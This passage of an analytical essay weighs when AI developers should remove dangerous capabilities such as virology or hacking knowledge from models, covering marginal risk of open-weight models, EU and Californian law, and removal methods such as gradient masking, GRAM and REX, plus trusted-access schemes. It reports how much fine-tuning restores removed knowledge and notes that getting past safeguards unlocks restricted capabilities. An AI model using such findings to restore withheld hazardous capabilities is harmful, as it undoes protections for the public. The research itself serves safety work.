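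Publishing the capability now yields a gain of 10 million dollars if d is low and a loss of 80 million if d is high. The developer can instead publish the model without the capability and wait for the tests. If d is low, it can then add the capability for the remaining nine years, for a gain of 9 million dollars, and if d is high, it can leave the capability out. Waiting costs at most 1 million dollars and may save 80 million, so it is the better choice whenever the chance that d is high exceeds about 1.2 percent.

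The developer could often add the capability later without pretraining the model again, because teaching a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data takes little additional training, which is also why filtering is a weak safeguard.

The main weakness of the example is that it assumes a year of testing will settle the matter. If testers still don't know after a year, the same argument favours waiting another year, and a temporary measure becomes permanent without anyone having shown that it was right. A developer that relies on the asymmetry should therefore say in advance what evidence would lead it to restore the capability, and by when it expects to have that evidence. Removal would then have something like the review and end date that confinement has.

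Waiting may also do far more harm than it does in the example. If a new disease spreads during that year, the missing virology might have helped researchers develop a treatment. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues more broadly that uncertainty doesn't justify restricting open models, though it accepts that the most advanced models may pose new and unfamiliar risks. A strict rule against anything that might end in disaster doesn't help here, because both publishing a capability and withholding it might. The asymmetry is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit and the delay is short, but it doesn't justify removing every capability that someone can imagine a terrorist using.

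### When other suppliers exist

The asymmetry also matters less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. If OpenAI had removed that knowledge from gpt-oss-120b, an attacker could have downloaded one of those models instead.

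Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that we should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology such as the internet already pose. They propose assessing this in six steps, which are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

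For example, email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so an open model that writes such messages may add little risk. But people who fine-tune open models to make sexual images of real individuals cause a new kind of harm that existing defences handle poorly. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that several had skipped steps. They point out that these studies are therefore insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though the omissions don't make them wrong.

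In the inequality, marginal risk bears on d, because removal can lower an attacker's chance of success only by as much as the model raises it above the next best alternative. A developer has to make this comparison to know what its own decision will change. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. They add that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically, and that one made on the day of release may not hold later, because fine-tuning by users can make the model more dangerous.

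This reasoning can lead to a worse outcome when every developer follows it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each with a million legitimate users who would lose 20 dollars from removal. The same ten attackers could use either model, and their chance of success would fall by 0.001 only if both developers removed the capability. For each developer, removing it alone would cost 20 million dollars and prevent nothing, so both keep it. Removing it together would cost 40 million dollars and prevent 100 million dollars of expected harm. This is the best reason to accept the complaint in *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the approach is anti-cooperative. The post adds that there are only three to ten leading developers, so even if they shared the total risk equally, each would be responsible for a large part of it.

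Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model raises the risk by 5 percent over the last one, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares this to the frog in slowly heating water and says that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use different starting points. Some compare a new model with a world that has only the technology of 2023, and others compare it with the most dangerous models already available. The second comparison makes almost any model look harmless.

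OpenAI had to decide whether to publish gpt-oss-120b without knowing who would use it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the company fine-tuned the model to do malicious things, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. This was a serious test, but Transformer objects that the set of existing models keeps changing, so each release changes the comparison for the next developer.

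*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that companies may misjudge their rivals' safeguards and weaken their own unnecessarily. But a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

A developer can at least make both comparisons. If a capability adds little even to the technology of 2023, there is no case for removing it. If it adds a lot to that technology but little to what competitors already offer, removing it alone would probably achieve nothing, and the developer should say so openly and press for a rule that also binds its competitors. The case for acting alone is strongest when the developer would be the first to publish a capability, because nobody else supplies it yet.

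### Letting tests decide

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, after reports that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed the ban, partly because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and wanted this testing to be mandatory. He argued that whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

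Amodei worries that capable models may let people quickly turn widely available materials into viruses that could cause a pandemic, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. If he is right, giving everyone the same knowledge would help attackers more than defenders. He presents this as a question to settle by testing, and says that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree.

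Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear rules that would protect the largest companies from competition. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but doubts that restricting access would stop sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's proposal would apply to its own models too, and would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. But an open-weight developer would find the tests harder to pass, because it can't rely on monitoring or account bans to make up for dangerous capabilities they reveal.

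Testing is better than guessing, but it can answer only part of the question. Tests can show what a model can do, trials with volunteers can show how much it helps people, and attempts to restore a removed capability can show how hard it is to recover. None of these shows how many people will want to use the model for harm or how much scientists would lose without the capability. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and therefore which results would justify removal.

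### Foreseeable misuse in law

Legislators have long had to write rules for products whose future users are unknown. The European Union's AI Act does this partly through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of such misuse even if they don't know who will misuse the system, and they can't avoid this duty just by forbidding misuse in the instructions.

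The definition doesn't fit general-purpose models well, because their developers haven't chosen most of the purposes in advance. The Act has separate rules for the most capable of these models, whose developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and staged access, but it doesn't require any particular one.

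California's 2025 law on frontier models takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the law lets them choose the measures. Other jurisdictions differ. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) surveys the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish advanced models openly.

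Neither the European code nor the Californian law requires a developer to remove a capability, but a general duty to mitigate risk can have much the same effect on a developer that wants to publish weights. Under the code, developers should use safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Refusal training, filters and account checks can't meet that standard once the weights are public, so a developer that has found a serious biological risk can only remove the capability or keep the model closed. Even removal may not be enough if the capability is easy to restore.

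## Removing a capability for some users and keeping it for others

When a developer deletes dangerous virology knowledge from a model, people who design vaccines lose it too. Deleting the ability to break into computers also affects people who test their own networks, and teachers in both fields lose help with ordinary coursework. The developer could avoid much of this by giving most people a model without the capability and a few people a model with it. This would require an affordable way to make both models and a way to decide who gets the full one.

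### What honest users lose

Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory measured this loss on three open-weight models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). They removed hazardous biology from one copy of each model and hazardous computer security from another, then gave both copies MMLU, a widely used test of exam questions. They scored the neighbouring subjects separately, using ten biology and health subjects for biology and four computer-science subjects for computer security. The percentages below are for Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

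| What they removed | Neighbouring subjects, before and after | All other subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Hazardous computer security | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |

The overall average doesn't show most of this damage. Removing hazardous biology lowered the total score by only about 5 points, because biology and health make up 15 percent of the questions. Each question has four options, so the model can get some right by guessing. Assuming it guesses whenever it can't answer, the share of questions in those subjects that it could answer without guessing fell from about 83 percent to about 56 percent, a drop that a student revising for a medical exam would notice.

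However, a model may lose little in neighbouring subjects because it has kept the dangerous knowledge too. This largely explains the small loss when Jin and colleagues tried RMU alone on another model, Intern-S2. Its score in biology and health fell only from 88.7 to 85.8, but after ordinary fine-tuning it got 81.0 percent on the hazardous biology questions, compared with 83.4 for the original.

Filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when EleutherAI's classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

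Better methods could avoid some of these losses, but others come from entanglement, where harmful and useful skills depend on the same knowledge. This is different from accidental overlap in the network, such as the neuron that responded to both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer. Those subjects are unrelated, and different training might have kept them apart. But vaccine designers and people who want to make a virus deadlier both have to know how it escapes the immune system. Similarly, defenders check a software repair by attacking it. No training method can teach a model to do this only for defenders, since the task is the same until someone decides what to do with the result.

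*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving different users different capabilities. The most reliable way to do this would be to pretrain a separate model for each group of users on differently filtered data. But four dual-use subjects allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a developer that wanted all of them would have to pay for 16 pretraining runs.

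### Keeping a subject in its own part of the network

In ordinary training, any batch of text can change any of the model's weights. After each batch, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies only part of this change. If the batch is about virology, for example, the procedure updates only the weights reserved for virology. The knowledge collects in those weights, which the developer can later delete.

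Shilov and colleagues published a version of this approach, called selective gradient masking, in December 2025. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text, to a small number of weights reserved in every layer. They sorted the articles into three groups using topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier.

- On biology articles, the whole model made predictions, but only the reserved weights changed.
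- On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- On all remaining articles, training went on as usual and any weight could change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and compared the resulting model with two filtered models. The weak filter had removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. In the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It therefore kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. The method reduced general performance to that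 of an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute.

A model trained on biology articles ended up knowing less biology than one that never saw them, because many articles outside the biology category also contain some biology. When a filter misses these articles, ordinary weights learn from them. With masking, the reserved weights are already good at biology by the time the model sees them, so the reserved weights pick up much of the biology in the unlabelled text.

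Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. They also examined individual updates and found that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the reserved weights. Leakage fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

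The method's main advantage is this tolerance of bad labels. It withstood fine-tuning much longer than RMU but is no more durable than filtering. Restoring biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning for both the masked model and the strictly filtered one, and 325 for the weakly filtered one. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt, as with filtering. Their models were far too small to test on dangerous tasks, and the dangerous part of a real training set would probably be much smaller than 3.7 percent.

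### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues published GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, in July 2026. It extends the same idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core module and adds a small auxiliary module for each dual-use subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

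Here h_in is the signal that enters the layer, E_core and Eᵢ are the core and auxiliary modules, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. Training and deletion then work as follows:

1. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. On some of these batches, a randomly chosen auxiliary module also takes part and learns.
2. For a batch about virology, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The virology module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it only some of the time.
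3. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a group of users shouldn't have. Every version keeps the core.

Randomly activating the modules in the first step prepares the core to work with or without them. In a small test on children's stories, a core that had never trained alongside the modules performed worse when one of them was on. If a module was always on during general training, the core came to depend on it and performed much worse without it. Moderate settings avoided both problems.

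In the second step, the developer chooses how often the core may learn from dual-use text. If it never does, dual-use subjects stay well isolated, but the model learns them less well and the core misses general lessons from the text. If it always does, the model becomes better at everything, including the subjects the developer wants to be able to delete. In their test on real dual-use subjects, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from half of the batches of dual-use text.

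### Measuring what GRAM removes

A given reduction in prediction error may take little training early in a run and a great deal later. Roland and colleagues therefore convert errors into amounts of training. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its error as it learns. The compute ratio of another model on some subject is then

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error) / (training in its whole run)

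Their first experiment trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. In one version, they kept the module for alien encounters and deleted the one for deadlines. The compute ratio was 0.99 for aliens and 0.61 for deadlines, which means this version predicted alien stories as well as the ordinary model did after 99% of its training, and deadline stories as well as it did after 61%.

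With a ratio of 0.61, GRAM meets the working definition of removal on this measure, at least before any fine-tuning, because a filtered model that had never seen the deadline stories got 0.65. A model can get such a ratio without seeing those stories because much of what happens in them also happens in other children's stories. The effect of removal is also visible in the generated stories. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, the version with the alien module wrote about a small glowing alien, and the version without it wrote about robots working in the fields.

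To test how durable the forgetting was, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the forgotten stories. For comparison, they included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject. The results are average compute ratios on the forgotten topics.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
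| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning made all three better at the forgotten topics, but GRAM stayed level with filtering, while MaxEnt returned almost to the ordinary model's performance.

A second experiment used a model with 800 million weights and more realistic subjects. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each added about 40 million tokens and had their own module. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. GRAM again came close to filtering in both what it kept and what it removed, and fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

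One GRAM training run can produce all 16 combinations of these four subjects. The main results cover five of them: the core alone and the core with each single module. Roland and colleagues also switched on all four modules together, a combination that never occurred in training, and the model did no worse at virology. A simpler method did about as well in the main comparison. It trains a model on general data only, then uses LoRA to train a separate set of added weights on each dual-use subject. But the LoRA model became worse at every subject when several sets were active at once.

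GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed half of the labels. Its compute ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which treated the unlabelled text as general. This matters because nobody can label a whole pretraining corpus perfectly. However, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss unusual documents more often. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

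They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, the compute ratio fell as the models grew, meaning that larger models lagged further behind ordinary models of the same size. As with filtering, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

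The recovery test also used much less data than some others. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, whereas Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million to restore biology to their model, and EleutherAI used 300 million. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited adversary, and that more data or computing would probably restore part of the capability, as it does with filtered models. They also used the same amount of fine-tuning data as the models and their training data grew, so it shrank relative to what the ordinary model had learned from. That alone would make larger models look harder to restore, although the difficulty would be real for an attacker who can find only half a million tokens.

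These tests measured only text prediction, so nobody has shown that deleting the virology module leaves a model unable to help with a virology project. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Removable parts for a model that already exists

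Both methods require the developer to reserve space for each subject before pretraining. REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, works on a finished model if it is a mixture of experts. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer, and its router chooses eight.

REX first identifies the experts that activate more on hazardous text than on general text. It copies eight of these in each layer and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts. Penalties also push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Vetted users get the model with the copies. For the public version, the developer deletes the copies and applies RMU lightly to the remaining model.

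On Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues got these scores on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% |
| Full version for vetted users | 80.8% |
| Copies deleted, before RMU | 62.9% |
| Public version | 32.4% |
| Public version after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% |
| Full version after the same fine-tuning, copies then deleted | 42.8% |

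Jin and colleagues emphasise the last figure, 42.8 percent. This is a large improvement over RMU alone, where the same fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. It is the relevant figure for a developer that wants to finish training its own model before release. The copies are still attached during that training and absorb much of what the model relearns, and the developer then deletes them again.

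But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies. For that person the relevant score is 63.0, which means fine-tuning restored about two-thirds of the original model's margin above guessing. The fine-tuning data did not include the life sciences, and an attacker could choose virology text instead. Before RMU was applied, deleting the copies left the score at 62.9, so much of the knowledge had never moved into them. REX makes it easier to keep two versions of one model. It protects published weights better than RMU alone, but the protection is still weak.

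### What companies did in 2026

The leading companies also give different users different capabilities, but mainly by changing the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. TechSpot reports that selected biology researchers also received Mythos 5. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the safeguards on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

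Anthropic was cautious because models of this class were very good at attacking computers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the safeguards act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Each mistake does less harm than a refusal would, since the user still gets an answer from an older but fairly capable model. But a virologist who works entirely within the restricted area may get the older model much of the time.

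OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about computer intrusion, and only a small group of testers was to get the full capabilities. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen these restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Safeguards have advantages for a closed model because the company can adjust them without retraining and give a vetted customer access immediately. But the public and restricted versions of Claude, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hold the same knowledge, so anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards gains some of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have all of them. If Anthropic deleted the dual-use modules from the public version, neither a clever prompt nor a stolen copy of that version would be enough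 to recover the deleted capabilities, although the company would still have to guard the full version.

ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. That comparison doesn't show the experiment worked, because Opus 4.7 was less capable overall. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the experiment, since it released the model with safeguards that block high-risk requests.

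Opus 4.7 also came with an application scheme for security professionals who do legitimate work such as testing networks. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme had grown from one level of access to three. It covered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and offered qualifying professionals advanced cyber capabilities with less blocking.

### Deciding whom to trust

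Removing a capability for everyone avoids judgements about individuals and the worry about disrespecting them. A trusted-access scheme brings both back, because someone has to decide whether a particular virologist may use a capability that other users may not, and a refusal is a judgement about her.

Vetting applicants is easier than screening every user, because there are fewer of them and they supply evidence about themselves. Even a very accurate test of all users would flag mostly innocent people. But vetting requires applicants to prove they are trustworthy. Terry Foucha won his case against a similar burden, a Louisiana law that kept him in a psychiatric hospital unless he could prove he was not dangerous. An applicant has much less at stake, since she is asking for a tool and not for her freedom, so it seems fair to ask her for some proof.

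An applicant's employer is the easiest thing to check, but relying on it favours people at large companies and well-known universities over students, independent researchers who look for software flaws, and the only person running the computers at a small hospital. Employment is also rather weak evidence of what someone will do. Biopreparat's scientists, who developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union, had respectable jobs, and a customer in good standing may turn out to be a reseller. Past conduct is better evidence, and applicants are responsible for it, but people early in their careers have little record to judge.

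A developer can rely less on such judgements by asking what the applicant needs as well as whether she is trustworthy. Roland and colleagues apply the computer security principle of least privilege to models, so that people have only the permissions their task requires. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs help with virology but not with breaking into networks. Roland and colleagues observe that access schemes now usually apply to whole models and accounts, so a user gets either the full model or one that is weaker in every subject. Separate modules, or separate safeguards for each subject, would limit the harm if the developer trusted the wrong person or a thief took over an honest person's account. Refusing a capability because an applicant's work doesn't require it is also less insulting than refusing it because the company doesn't trust her.

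Some honest applicants will fail, so there should be a way to appeal. At a minimum, the applicant needs to know why she failed, and someone other than the first reviewer should look at the case again. But detailed reasons also help an impostor learn what to fake next time. A company could publish its general criteria and tell each applicant which one she didn't meet, without explaining how it detects false documents.

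The developer may not be a neutral judge of who should have access. A security firm with access to the best model has an advantage over a competitor without it, and the developer may do business with one of them. If such models become necessary for doing a job, refusing someone access will come close to excluding them from a profession. The case for letting an outside body hear appeals will then be much stronger than it is now.

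A government can restrict a whole class of people instead of judging each user individually. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign users from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a rule takes little work to apply and treats every member of the class alike. There is also some case for it when the danger comes from other states, because a government can check a citizen's record and prosecute a citizen who lies, but often can't do either with someone abroad.

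But nationality is much weaker evidence about a person than a seat on a plane with an infected passenger. A health authority can test the passengers or release them after two weeks, while a foreigner cannot show that the rule is wrong about her. The rule denies access to a foreign hospital's security team and grants it to an American who plans an attack. People also seldom choose their nationality, and Douglas thought a prediction might be unfair if it relied on something the person didn't choose.

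The ban also withheld a broad range of capabilities. Fable 5 was the version with safeguards, and most people would have used it for work unrelated to viruses or intrusion. If the worry is that foreign attackers will get past those safeguards, a model with removable modules would allow a narrower rule. Foreign users could have the model without its knowledge of dangerous subjects, and anyone wrongly restricted would lose only that knowledge.
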